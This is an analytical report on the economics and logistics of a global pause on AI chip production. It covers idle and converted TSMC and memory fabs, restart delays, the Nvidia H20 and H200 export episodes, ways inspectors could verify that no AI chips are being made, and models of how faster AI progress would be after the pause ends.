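The largest item is depreciation, which spreads the price of buildings and machines over the years the company expects to use them. TSMC has already bought these machines, or owes money for them, so depreciation takes no new cash. But the loss is real, because the machines are becoming obsolete without making anything. Two years of depreciation at this rate would reduce the book value of TSMC's factories and equipment by more than a third.

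Excluding depreciation and amortisation, an idle TSMC would spend about NT$204 billion a quarter, or $6.4 billion at the exchange rate of the time. Over two years that comes to about $51 billion, close to the $53 billion of the US CHIPS Act. A government could pay roughly this amount to keep TSMC ready to restart, but that would not replace the company's lost profit, which is several times larger.

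TSMC could nearly pay for this by itself. In June 2026 it had NT$3,134 billion in cash, and customers owed it NT$436 billion. After collecting that money and paying all debts and bills due within a year, it would have about NT$1,712 billion left, slightly more than the NT$1,630 billion that two idle years would cost. It also had short-term investments it could sell. But this calculation leaves no money for new factories. TSMC spent NT$847 billion on buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026, more than a year of idling would cost in cash, so its managers would have a strong reason to stop construction first.

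Lost sales are much larger than the idle costs, and the loss grows every quarter. *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports TSMC revenue of $46.72 billion for July to September 2026 and a forecast of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion for the next quarter. Eight quarters at the July-to-September level would bring in about $374 billion.

This is the cost of closing the whole company, which a pause on AI chips would not require. TSMC earned 65 percent of its June-quarter revenue from high-performance computing, which includes accelerators but also processors for ordinary servers and personal computers, and another 22 percent from phones. A halt confined to accelerators would therefore cost well under two-thirds of sales, and less still if other products could fill the empty lines. The remaining products would have to cover more of the fixed costs, though.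 TSMC said in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that slightly fuller factories were part of the reason its gross margin rose to 67.7 percent, so emptier factories would tend to lower it.

### Contracts, suppliers and staff

TSMC has long-term agreements to buy materials, equipment, maintenance and energy at fixed quantities and prices. In a shutdown, it would have to pay, renegotiate or argue that a government order releases it. As of June 2026, it also held NT$234 billion (about $7.3 billion) in advance payments from customers to reserve production capacity. TSMC can return these payments or deduct them from later bills once a customer has met the terms, and customers who received no chips would presumably ask for their money back.

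TSMC's subsidiaries in the United States, Germany, Japan and China have also signed government grant agreements that include construction timelines. If a pause stopped construction as well as production, these governments would have to change the timelines or penalise TSMC for obeying an order that some of them had helped to make.

Equipment makers would lose sales in a halt because chipmakers would cancel expansion. According to S&P Global (2026), TSMC planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity in 2026, with much of the increase going to its 2-nanometre fabs and advanced packaging. In June it owed contractors and equipment suppliers NT$291 billion for work and machines it had already received. These companies also sell to fabs that make other chips, but two years without orders for new AI capacity could force them to cut their own staff and suppliers. TSMC would then find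 it harder to buy machines at restart, even if it had kept its factories in perfect condition.

Keeping people may be harder than keeping machines. TSMC's profit-sharing bonus made up 28 percent of its staff costs in the June quarter. Because the bonus depends on profits, a complete halt would cut average pay by more than a quarter even if nobody lost a job. In July 2026, 81 percent of the staff in Samsung's contract chipmaking division wanted to leave because colleagues in the memory division were receiving far larger bonuses, according to TechNews' *三星獎金制度掀內亂！記憶體員工獎金多，81% 晶圓代工部門想離職* (2026). Not everyone who wants to leave does, and in a worldwide halt there would be fewer chipmakers to move to. Engineers could still go to other industries, and the best of them would have the most choice.

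Memory makers have less protection than TSMC. Their industry has shrunk from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three, mostly because companies went bankrupt when prices collapsed after a boom. All three are expanding for AI customers. If a pause removed those customers just as the new fabs opened, memory makers would be left with excess capacity and debts from the boom.

### Taiwan and South Korea

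The cost of a pause might fall on countries that didn't decide on it. Customers with headquarters in the United States supplied 76 percent of TSMC's revenue in the June quarter, and customers in Taiwan supplied 6 percent. But most of TSMC's factories and employees are in Taiwan, and it pays much of its tax there. Its income tax expense for that quarter was NT$156 billion, or about $4.9 billion.

South Korea could lose even more accelerator revenue than Taiwan, because memory accounts for most of the spending on accelerator components and two of the three companies that make HBM are Korean. The Korean companies are in an easier position in one respect, because the world is short of ordinary memory.

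Warm idling also leaves the factories exposed to local hazards. TSMC warned in its 2024 annual report that most of its plants, and those of many of its suppliers, are in areas prone to natural disasters and may face shortages of electricity or water. During a shortage, idle factories would compete with households for water or power, and officials might find it hard to defend supplying factories that are not producing chips.

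Under a 1987 agreement, Taiwan's government has the unusual right to use up to 35 percent of TSMC's capacity, provided that this does not harm the company's commitments to its customers. It had not invoked this right as of June 2026. Those commitments leave little capacity for the government to claim during a boom, but many of them would be suspended during a halt, and the government could then ask for chips that Taiwan itself needed.

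### Restarting the lines

NXP has described how it restarted after a complete shutdown in 2021. Power, gas and water returned in late February. Facilities staff then spent several days restoring the safety, heating and cooling systems, and several more days measuring the gases in the air. More employees entered the clean rooms on February 27. By mid-March the first operations had resumed, but NXP was still validating the safety of the sites.

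Only then could engineers requalify the machines, which means proving that each one works to its specification again. They powered up each machine, checked it for damage and counted the particles it shed, including those as small as a thousandth of the width of a hair. Even one particle could mean they had to look for the cause. Powering up the machines took many days, and getting them ready for production took several more. NXP also inspected every wafer that had been in the line when the power went out.

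After a warm idle, engineers could skip much of this work, because the clean rooms would have stayed in their normal condition. But NXP restarted two fabs with help from suppliers whose other customers were mostly still operating. At the end of a worldwide pause, every accelerator line would need spare parts and visiting specialists in the same few weeks, so some fabs would have to wait.

The next step is to recover yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. Engineers raise it by making many wafers, finding the faults and adjusting the machines, and they lose practice when production stops. If yield fell from 80 percent to 60 percent, the same number of wafers would produce a quarter fewer working chips. The problem would be worse for accelerators whose designs were finished during the pause, because no fab would have made them before. A government could reduce the problem by allowing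 trial runs too small to add noticeably to the stock of chips.

Losing staff would slow all of these steps. New technicians can learn the written procedures, but experienced ones know how a particular machine behaves and which alarms matter. A fab's restart would depend on keeping its core team on full pay through the pause.

Suppose requalification takes two months and the first wafers take another four to become accelerators. New chips would start to arrive six months after production was allowed to resume. If the stock was 1.24 when the last shipments ended and the lines then returned to their old pace of 0.79 a year, the stock would be about 1.64 one year after the pause. With better designs, as in the earlier example, the pace would be 1.40 a year and the stock about 1.94. If production had continued to grow throughout the pause, developers would have had 4.84 on the first day after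 it.

Developers would thus resume work with roughly the machines they had before the pause and would have to wait for more. Governments could shorten the wait by letting the fabs restart some months before the pause ended.

### The expansion that does not happen

Halting fab construction limits supply for longer than halting production. In 2023 and 2024, memory makers were losing money and cut their spending on new fabs, and TSMC invested less than it had in 2022. Demand for AI chips was already rising, and CNAS attributes much of the 2026 shortage to these decisions. The head of SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030. Two years of modest cuts have therefore limited supply well after they ended, and a pause that stopped all expansion would probably cause a larger shortfall.

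In June 2026, a strike by South Korean concrete transport workers stalled construction at Samsung and SK Hynix sites. Chen (2026) warned in *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* that a long strike could also delay production.

Car makers cancelled chip orders early in the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, and when demand returned, chipmakers had given their capacity to other customers. The shortage cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion in 2021. Buyers then ordered more chips than they needed in the hope of getting enough, and chipmakers overbuilt in response. After an AI pause, TSMC and the memory makers would again have to guess how many of the sudden new orders reflected real demand, and the recent overbuilding gives them reason to wait before building more.

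Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, the delay between planning an AI project and deploying the result. A company that wants a few thousand accelerators can rent them almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. At around $30 billion of investment, chipmakers have to upgrade existing fabs, which takes about two years because the main machines alone take 12 to 18 months to arrive. At around $300 billion, they need new fabs, which Epoch AI estimates would take four to five years.

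The effect of longer lead times accumulates. When Epoch AI made the estimate, it put OpenAI's compute at more than $15 billion, growing about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

The estimate is rough. Epoch AI accepts that the added delay could be as little as four months for each tenfold increase, and companies can shorten it by spending more or by applying for permits before they have the money. The four to five years for a new fab include permits and other preparation, while CNAS gives two to four years for construction alone. But Epoch AI left out the time needed to train workers, which would matter more after a pause in which many had left. The 2026 shortage supports the general idea, because AI companies had the money to buy more chips but the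 fabs to make them did not exist.

In the shared example, raising the stock from 1 to 4.84 is about two-thirds of a tenfold increase on the logarithmic scale that Epoch AI uses, so it would add about eight months to the lead time, with or without a pause. Two years of continued construction would be enough to complete a fab upgrade and about half of a new fab. If construction stops during the pause, that work would still have to be done afterward.

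A government that idles the fabs therefore also has to decide whether construction can continue at the sites next to them. If chipmakers completed all the capacity they would have built without a pause and left it idle, they could produce 3.82 a year at restart instead of 0.79, provided the untested lines worked as planned. With the same six-month delay, the stock would reach about 3.15 after one year and about 6.97 after two. Idling would then postpone the large stock of chips by about a year and a half, and developers would receive the chips steadily instead of all at once.

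## If factories convert: phone chips, ordinary memory and other products

A factory that converts to other products keeps its staff working and earns money towards its fixed costs, unlike an idle one. Processor fabs can change products fairly easily and memory makers can change part of their lines, but advanced packaging has few other uses. Finding customers is the harder problem, because AI companies now buy most of what the newest lines produce.

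### Processor fabs

The same fab machines can make an accelerator or a phone processor, depending on the masks, the patterned plates from which a lithography machine prints each layer. TSMC already makes phone processors for Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek, and laptop processors for Intel, on its 3-nanometre process. It could start more of these chips as soon as their designers ordered them, and the first would be ready a few months later. A company with no suitable design would need a year or more to produce one and would then have to pay for a new set of masks.

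In 2025, other customers could have taken over the AI wafers without much trouble. They would have needed to buy only about a ninth more 3- to 5-nanometre wafers, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Since then, accelerators have been moving to the 3-nanometre lines. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, estimate that AI products, including the ordinary processors and network chips in AI data centres, will take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. To fill those lines without AI, other customers would have to buy about 2.5 times as many wafers as they otherwise would in 2026, and about seven times as many in 2027.

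Phone makers could not use all the processors that converted factories could make. Chiam and colleagues put phone makers' 2026 orders at 437,000 wafers of 3-nanometre chips, which implies that AI products use at least 650,000. If each wafer holds about 500 working phone processors, switching the AI wafers to phone chips would produce more than 300 million extra processors a year. People buy a little over a billion phones a year, and most are cheaper models that use older chips.

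TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at only about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025, before most accelerators moved to them, according to CNAS. TSMC has added capacity since, and phone makers are moving their best chips to its 2-nanometre process. Some demand would return, because Apple and others have complained that they cannot get enough wafers. TSMC could also cut prices to attract chips now made on older processes, but it would earn less per wafer and take work from its older fabs.

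### Memory lines

Jishnu and Ansari (2026) note in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* that HBM comes from the same production lines as ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones, laptops and servers. A memory maker can therefore start ordinary DRAM wafers in place of HBM wafers. Dies already finished for HBM are harder to redirect because their layout is designed for stacking.

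The equipment that thins memory dies and bonds them into stacks has fewer uses. Some high-capacity server modules also contain stacked dies, but making them could occupy only a small part of this equipment. Most of the stacking lines would be idle even if manufacturers sold every memory wafer they made.

Memory makers already have a reason to shift away from HBM. Samsung confirmed on April 30, 2026 that ordinary DRAM was more profitable, according to Digital Today. In June, Wccftech's *After Earning Major Profits From HBM, SK Hynix Now Plans To Prioritize* relayed reports that SK Hynix was delaying the move of some lines to the next generation of HBM to sell more ordinary memory.

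Switching products still takes time. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reports TrendForce's finding that memory makers could not match their output to what server companies wanted, even within ordinary DRAM. The memory makers were short of components and of packaging and testing capacity, and could not quickly change what their fabs made.

### Who would buy the extra memory

When sales of phones and PCs fell after the pandemic, memory makers had far more chips than they could sell. Micron announced in November 2022 that it would start about 20 percent fewer wafers, and by mid-2023 the cut was close to 30 percent. Its revenue still halved, from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion in the year to August 2023. Customers had been using memory they already had in stock, so orders fell much further than sales of phones and PCs.

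By 2025 memory was in short supply. Some DRAM prices rose more than 600 percent that year, according to CNAS, and prices for NAND storage memory rose more than 300 percent. A 64-gigabyte server memory module cost about $265 in the third quarter and $450 in the fourth, Wccftech reported.

DRAM prices kept rising in 2026. Global DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter, up 369 percent in a year, while shipments grew only about 4 percent, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. Average prices therefore rose about 4.5-fold. At the previous year's prices, the same chips would have sold for about $44 billion.

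Forecasters expected the shortage to continue. Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) reported that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two to three quarters. This presumably refers to supply for buyers outside data centres, since total shipments had been growing. TrendForce forecast further price rises of 10 to 15 percent for the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for 2027, listed in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, add up to a further rise of 8 to 31 percent over that year.

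High memory prices have driven some customers away. CNAS cites forecasts that the PC market will shrink by 11 percent and the phone market by 13 percent in 2026. Cheaper memory would bring many of these buyers back, but they would need only a small part of what converted HBM lines could make.

Figures from Chiam and colleagues imply that HBM makes up about 9 percent of DRAM demand in 2026, measured in bits. Because HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per bit as ordinary memory, the wafers used for HBM could instead produce ordinary memory equal to 26 to 35 percent of total DRAM demand. All consumer devices account for about 28 percent of that demand, so reversing a 10 to 15 percent fall in their sales would absorb only 3 to 4 percent of the total.

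A strict pause would also reduce demand for ordinary memory. AI already accounts for most DRAM demand, according to CNAS, and AI servers need a lot of ordinary memory as well as HBM. Each main processor in Nvidia's newest racks comes with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory, three times the previous generation's amount. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. If a pause stopped these companies from buying servers, the memory shortage would probably end even if manufacturers converted no HBM lines.

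Other buyers could take up some of the surplus. Many businesses have old servers to replace, and phone and laptop makers could put more memory in each device. But a glut larger than the one in 2022 and 2023 seems more likely than other buyers taking the whole surplus. Phone and PC buyers would benefit from lower prices, while memory makers would still have to pay for fabs they had built for AI customers. If the pause allowed companies to keep buying servers for existing models, the surplus would be much smaller, and factories would have much less need to convert.

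### Packaging lines

TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines would be the hardest to fill. According to Epoch AI, the four largest AI chip designers used between 83 and 99 percent of the lines' capacity in each quarter of 2025. Their share was 84 percent in the fourth quarter, so the remaining customers would have to buy about six times as much to replace them. TSMC has also been expanding the lines, which are expected to reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026.

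Some network switches and specialised processors need packaging like CoWoS, but phone processors use simpler and cheaper packages. Most CoWoS lines would therefore stand idle if accelerator production paused, even if TSMC found other work for its fabs.

### The H20: what happened to the capacity

Nvidia's China-only H20 is the clearest case of a government order stopping one accelerator line. On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the chip. NVIDIA (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales that quarter before the order, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA Crushes Earnings On Huge Data Center And Gaming Demand* reported $2.5 billion in lost sales after it.

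Epoch AI attributes $1.9 billion of Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge to a write-down of inventory, which it estimates was equivalent to 600,000 to 700,000 H20s. At 0.15 H100-equivalents each, that is about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The chips still worked, and Nvidia could still sell them if the government changed its mind.

Nvidia cancelled its customers' orders and the capacity it had booked at TSMC, according to a report by The Information that Dunya News carried. TSMC then used the lines to make chips for other customers. In July, about three months after restricting H20 sales, the US government said it would license them again. By then TSMC's 4-nanometre capacity was full, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H20 Production Faces Challenges?* (2025).

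Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said restarting the H20 supply chain would take nine months. But Nvidia ordered 300,000 more H20s that same month, on top of the 600,000 to 700,000 it already had, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Adds 300K H20 Orders on China Demand Surge* (2025). It had sold about a million in 2024, according to Business Day's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips for China, boosting TSMC production* (2025).

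TSMC could refill the lines within months because many other companies wanted chips on the same process, including designers of other accelerators. In a worldwide pause on accelerators, those designers would cancel orders too.

### The H200: stopped, restarted and stopped again

The H200 is a more powerful Nvidia accelerator of the same generation. Nvidia had around 700,000 in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites, and probably intended them for China. The US government approved sales to China in January 2026, but the Chinese government restricted purchases to support Chinese chipmakers, according to Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026).

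In early March 2026, Nvidia stopped making H200s for China and moved its TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin, its next generation of hardware, according to a Financial Times report in The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin*. Less than two weeks later, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said customers had placed orders and that the company was restarting production (Axios, *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China*, 2026).

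The H200 and Vera Rubin use different generations of TSMC's process, so Nvidia could not simply have swapped one set of masks for another. The two products can share packaging capacity more easily. TSMC was also moving some steps of 3-nanometre production to other fabs, and wafer capacity freed from the H200 may have made room for those steps.

The first H200s reached Chinese buyers in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter ending in October, then stopped shipping them. It also left them out of its next forecast, according to Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

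About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100, so this stockpile equals about 3 percent of all the AI compute that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. It is a small hardware overhang of the kind a pause could create, because the chips are finished and their owners could install them soon after a government approved it.

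### Getting the capacity back

Car makers found it hard to recover the chip production capacity they had given up in 2020, because the customers who had taken it had no reason to give it back. In 2021, cars worth tens of thousands of dollars sat unfinished outside factories because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars each.

When a pause ended, Nvidia and Google would be in a stronger position than phone and car chip makers to bid for capacity. Accelerators earn TSMC far more than car chips do, and AI companies have already expanded their share of advanced wafers by outbidding phone makers. But they could not immediately buy capacity that was under contract to others. CNAS notes that long-term contracts already make some additional capacity unavailable at any price. If phone and PC makers signed three-year contracts at the start of a two-year pause, AI companies would have to wait another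 year for that capacity or pay them to leave early.

Converting fabs could slow the return of new accelerators slightly more than idling them. In the shared example, the stock is 1.24 when the pause ends, and production runs at 0.79 a year once it resumes. If changing back takes nine months, as Huang estimated for the H20, the stock would reach about 1.44 one year after the pause, compared with 1.64 in the earlier example of idle fabs, which assumed a six-month delay. With better chip designs, the stock would reach 1.59 after conversion and 1.94 after idling.

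The nine-month figure may be too pessimistic, because Huang was speaking when TSMC had little room for new orders. After a glut, TSMC might have plenty. A converted fab also avoids much of the decline that an idle one suffers. Its engineers keep working with the same process, so they would probably lose less yield when they went back to making accelerators. However, the HBM stacking and CoWoS lines would have been idle and would have to restart.

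### Telling an AI chip from other chips

A converted fab is harder to monitor than a closed one. No new wafers should leave a closed fab, while a converted one ships thousands a month, and inspectors must check that none of them are for accelerators. A converted fab also has the staff and machines to switch back quickly if its government decides to break the rules.

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that inspectors could confirm that a fab is making no AI chips. The article appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a book that argues for halting the development of superintelligent AI, and it presents inspection as a first-draft idea without describing a method in detail. The idea is plausible for most products, because AI accelerators differ from phone chips in several ways that inspectors could check.

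One is computing power. The compute forecast from AI 2027 uses two measures to define an AI chip:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

performance density = total processing performance ÷ die area in square millimetres

AI 2027 counts a chip as AI hardware if it scores at least 4,000 on total performance and at least 4 on performance density. The H100 scores about 15,800 and 19.4. A phone processor that performs 35 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a die of 100 square millimetres would score 280 and 2.8, which is below both limits but much closer on performance density.

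Gaming chips are harder to classify. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card from 2022, scores about 5,300 and 8.7, so this test would count it as an AI chip. A government could exempt gaming cards, but companies would then have a reason to buy them for AI. It could instead ban the most powerful ones, though this would do some harm to gamers and film studios. Any fixed limit would also give companies a reason to design chips that score just below it. Four chips that scored 3,950 each would have the same total performance as an H100, although connecting them would waste some of it.

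Inspectors could also check the size of the dies on the wafers. A wafer holds only a few dozen large accelerator dies but several hundred phone processors. However, a designer can divide an accelerator into smaller dies and join them during packaging, so finding small dies wouldn't prove that the fab has stopped making AI chips.

HBM gives clearer evidence. Only a handful of companies buy it unpackaged, according to CNAS, so a memory maker that kept producing it during a pause would have to explain who it was for. But this check would miss AI chips that use GDDR7, the memory in the newest gaming cards. 蘇 reports that demand for GDDR7 now comes mainly from AI chips.

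Inspectors would have to check packaging both at TSMC and at other companies. TSMC's process has been outsourced before, and Nvidia used the packaging company Amkor for H200s bound for China, according to Chiam and colleagues. Google and Amazon are also adopting an alternative from Intel for some of their accelerators.

Almost any pause would permit some products that are useful for AI. The ordinary processors and network switches in an AI data centre also work in a bank's data centre. If TSMC converted its accelerator lines to these chips, companies could stockpile them and need only accelerators at restart. Inspectors could not prevent this by examining the chips, because only the buyer and the intended use would differ.

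Even phones and laptops could in theory train an AI model if somebody connected enough of them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* discusses this in relation to Plan A, a proposed US-China agreement to regulate AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. Nobody could connect that many devices secretly, and slow connections between them would waste much of their computing power. The largest successful training run spread across different places has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips.

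The risk would grow if factories made many more consumer chips. Plan A suggests that if output were on course to reach about twice its current level, governments might have to cap it or require designs that cannot train AI. Astral Codex Ten expects output to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Converting TSMC's 3-nanometre AI wafers to phone processors would bring the date closer, but the extra 300 million processors a year would be far too few to double world production of phones and computers.

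## How a larger stock of chips speeds AI progress at restart

A larger stock of chips can speed up all of AI research because developers need computing power at almost every stage. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project (the forecasting group behind AI 2027 and Plan A), says that research to make models more capable uses computing power for training, experiments and running AI systems.

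### Training, experiments and AI researchers

A training run adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until the model performs its tasks well. A developer with five times as many chips can train a larger model, or train on more data, in the same time. This takes few new ideas, because the developer can scale up a method that worked before the pause. But a large run takes months, so the better model would appear well after the restart.

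Before a large training run, researchers test their ideas on smaller models. With more chips, they can run more tests at once, or larger ones, whose results are a better guide to the full-size model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of how AI might automate its own development, treats compute for experiments as a growing bottleneck. Once AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, further improvements in coding matter less and less, because researchers still have to wait for chips to run the experiment.

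AI systems can also do the research themselves. A company may need years to find and train more human researchers, but it can start another copy of an AI researcher as soon as it has the chips to run it. Doubling the number of copies will not usually double the speed of progress, because the copies duplicate some of each other's work and wait for the same experiments. Partly for this reason, compute adds more to research output than labour does in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a forecast by Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation organisation METR.

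After a pause, a larger stock of chips would let developers start more copies of existing models on the first day and run more experiments within weeks. Larger models would follow some months later and would be better at AI research. A company that normally split its compute evenly between research and customers could also nearly double its research compute by moving most of its customer-serving chips to research.

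### Software advances made during the pause

Better software lets developers get more from the same chips. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, combines the two in one measure:

effective compute = software efficiency × physical compute

In its example, one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Software efficiency multiplies the amount of computation, so a software advance is worth more to a developer with more chips.

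Software has recently contributed more than hardware to growth in effective compute. METR assumes that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that effective compute for AI training has recently grown about tenfold a year. Software efficiency is hard to measure, and METR calls its own estimates highly uncertain.

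A pause would slow software progress, because researchers could no longer test ideas on frontier models, but it would probably not stop it. The AI Futures Project expects engineers to keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models, even if their companies have to use all their compute to serve customers. Companies might also generate training data and save it for the restart.

Suppose that software efficiency grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year during a two-year pause, or 2.25 in total. In the shared example, effective compute at restart would then be 2.25 times its level at the start of the pause if chip production had halted, 5.8 times if it had stayed flat and 10.9 times if it had kept growing. Halting chip production would not prevent the 2.25-fold gain from software. Some of that gain would apply only to running models, not training them, but it would still let each chip run more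 AI researchers.

Developers could also come out of a pause with techniques they had discovered but not used. Plan A would let companies research new algorithms if they published them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, points out that a company that broke the agreement could adopt all the banned techniques almost at once.

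### Gan's formula for the pace of progress

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a simple formula for how fast a leading AI company advances:

rate of progress = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

- F is the capability of the company's best model, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K is all the compute the company has.
- x is the share of that compute it spends on capability research, so xK is its research compute.
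- φ(F), "phi of F", is the research productivity of a model with capability F. It captures how much AI speeds up the work of building its successor.
- ε, "epsilon", is the research elasticity, the exponent that says how much faster research goes when it gets more compute.

The scale runs from the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a company's software engineering, to top-expert-dominating AI, which outperforms the best human experts at almost every cognitive task. Gan applies the formula only to the time between these two milestones, which he calls the takeoff period, so it does not cover a pause that ends before AI can automate coding.

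Gan sets ε at 0.5, so the pace of research grows with the square root of research compute, and quadrupling that compute doubles the pace. He also assumes that a company's compute doubles every six months and that φ rises tenfold from the bottom of the scale to the top. Over an 18-month takeoff, compute grows 8-fold, which by itself makes research 2.8 times as fast. Better AI researchers multiply this by ten, so the pace rises 28-fold. The company covers the upper half of the scale in the last three months.

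Most of these numbers are assumptions, or judgments that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff without a pause | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Chance of catastrophe in that time | 75 percent | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Chance if the government caps each company's risk | 40 percent | AI Futures Project's judgment |
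| Growth of compute | doubles every 6 months | assumed |
| Research elasticity ε | 0.5 | assumed |
| Rise in research productivity φ | tenfold | assumed |
| Use of compute without a pause | 50 percent capability research, 5 percent safety, 45 percent customers | assumed |
| Effect of safety research | removes 8.3 percent of later danger a month | calculated to match the 40 percent |

Of these, only compute growth has been measured much. Gan cites research showing that the compute used to train machine-learning models had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. OpenAI's total compute grew at the same rate in 2025, about fourfold over the year. But Li estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows more slowly, by a factor of 2.6 a year, which means it doubles every 8.7 months. A single company can expand its compute faster than the world's stock grows for a while by taking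 a larger share of the chips, but all companies can't do this at once.

Nobody has measured ε for frontier AI research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a companion paper on international agreements, also labels its value as an assumption. The formula is therefore most useful for working out what follows from a given assumption about how much compute matters.

### Repeating the old path with one eighth of the compute

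Gan uses the formula to show that a company that waits can follow its old path with a smaller share of its compute, which Gan calls a replay. Without a pause, the company uses half its compute for capability research. If it starts a year late, its compute has quadrupled, so one eighth of the new total equals half of the old one. Both totals keep growing at the same rate, so one eighth remains enough. The company reaches every level of capability exactly 12 months late, at the same pace as before, and has seven eighths of its compute left for safety research and customers.

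The result depends on how fast the stock of chips grows but not on ε or φ, because the replay uses the same amount of research compute at each stage as the original path. If compute doubled every 12 months instead of every six, a company starting a year late would need a quarter of its compute for research. If the factories had closed and compute had not grown, the company would still need half. In the shared example, where the stock grows by a factor of 2.2 each year, the share of compute needed for research after a two-year pause would be about 10 percent with growing production and 19 percent with flat production, provided that growth resumed at the old rate.

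A large stock of chips makes rapid progress possible, but a company that limited the share of its compute used for research enough would advance no faster than before. Competition would push companies to use more of their compute for research. If a company resumed using its usual half for research after a one-year pause, it would have four times its old research compute and start at twice its old pace.

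Gan calculates that a 12-month pause would delay the end of such a company's takeoff by only 5.2 months, because the part after the restart would take 11.2 months instead of 18. The company would move through the first levels of capability twice as fast as it would have without a pause, but through the last ones only about 35 percent faster, since by then it would have had much more compute anyway. In this formula, the company keeps getting closer to where it would have been without a pause but never fully catches up, because it never makes up the research it missed.

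### How much faster: two estimates of the exponent

Davidson reports a stronger effect of compute than Gan assumes. According to Forethought, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. In the project's forecast, the intelligence explosion is the stage after AI has fully automated AI research, when AI systems improve themselves without needing human researchers. Davidson focuses mainly on an explosion driven by software, in which the systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on the chips they already have.

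If a tenfold increase in compute gives a fivefold speed-up, the exponent is log 5 ÷ log 10, or about 0.70. With that exponent, a hundredfold increase in compute would make the explosion 25 times faster, so it would take about two weeks instead of a year. With Gan's exponent of 0.5, it would be 10 times faster and take about five weeks.

In the shared example, the speed-up is the ratio of the stock at restart to the stock before the pause, raised to each exponent. The last two columns show the length of the takeoff after the restart if it would have taken 18 months without a pause. They assume that the pause begins when the company has an Automated Coder, that the company's compute changes in step with the world's stock, and that growth of 2.2 times a year resumes at once.

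| Stock at restart | Speed-up, ε = 0.5 | Speed-up, ε = 0.70 | Takeoff, ε = 0.5 | Takeoff, ε = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (production halts) | 1 | 1 | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2.58 (flow stays flat) | 1.6 times | 1.9 times | 12.4 months | 11.1 months |
| 4.84 (flow keeps growing) | 2.2 times | 3.0 times | 9.5 months | 7.7 months |

The times come from solving Gan's formula for a given stock m at restart:

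months after restart = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(18γ) − 1) ÷ m^ε]

Here γ (gamma) is ε times the monthly growth rate of compute, and that growth rate is ln 2.2 ÷ 12, or about 0.066. The result does not depend on φ, because the company passes through the same levels of capability with or without the pause.

Even with growing production, the company in this example finishes 14 to 16 months later than it would have without a pause. But the takeoff is much shorter, so governments and safety researchers have about half the time, or less, to respond during it. If production halts during the pause, the takeoff would probably take longer than 18 months, because idle factories need months to deliver new chips. With no new chips at all, it would take about 25 months at an exponent of 0.5.

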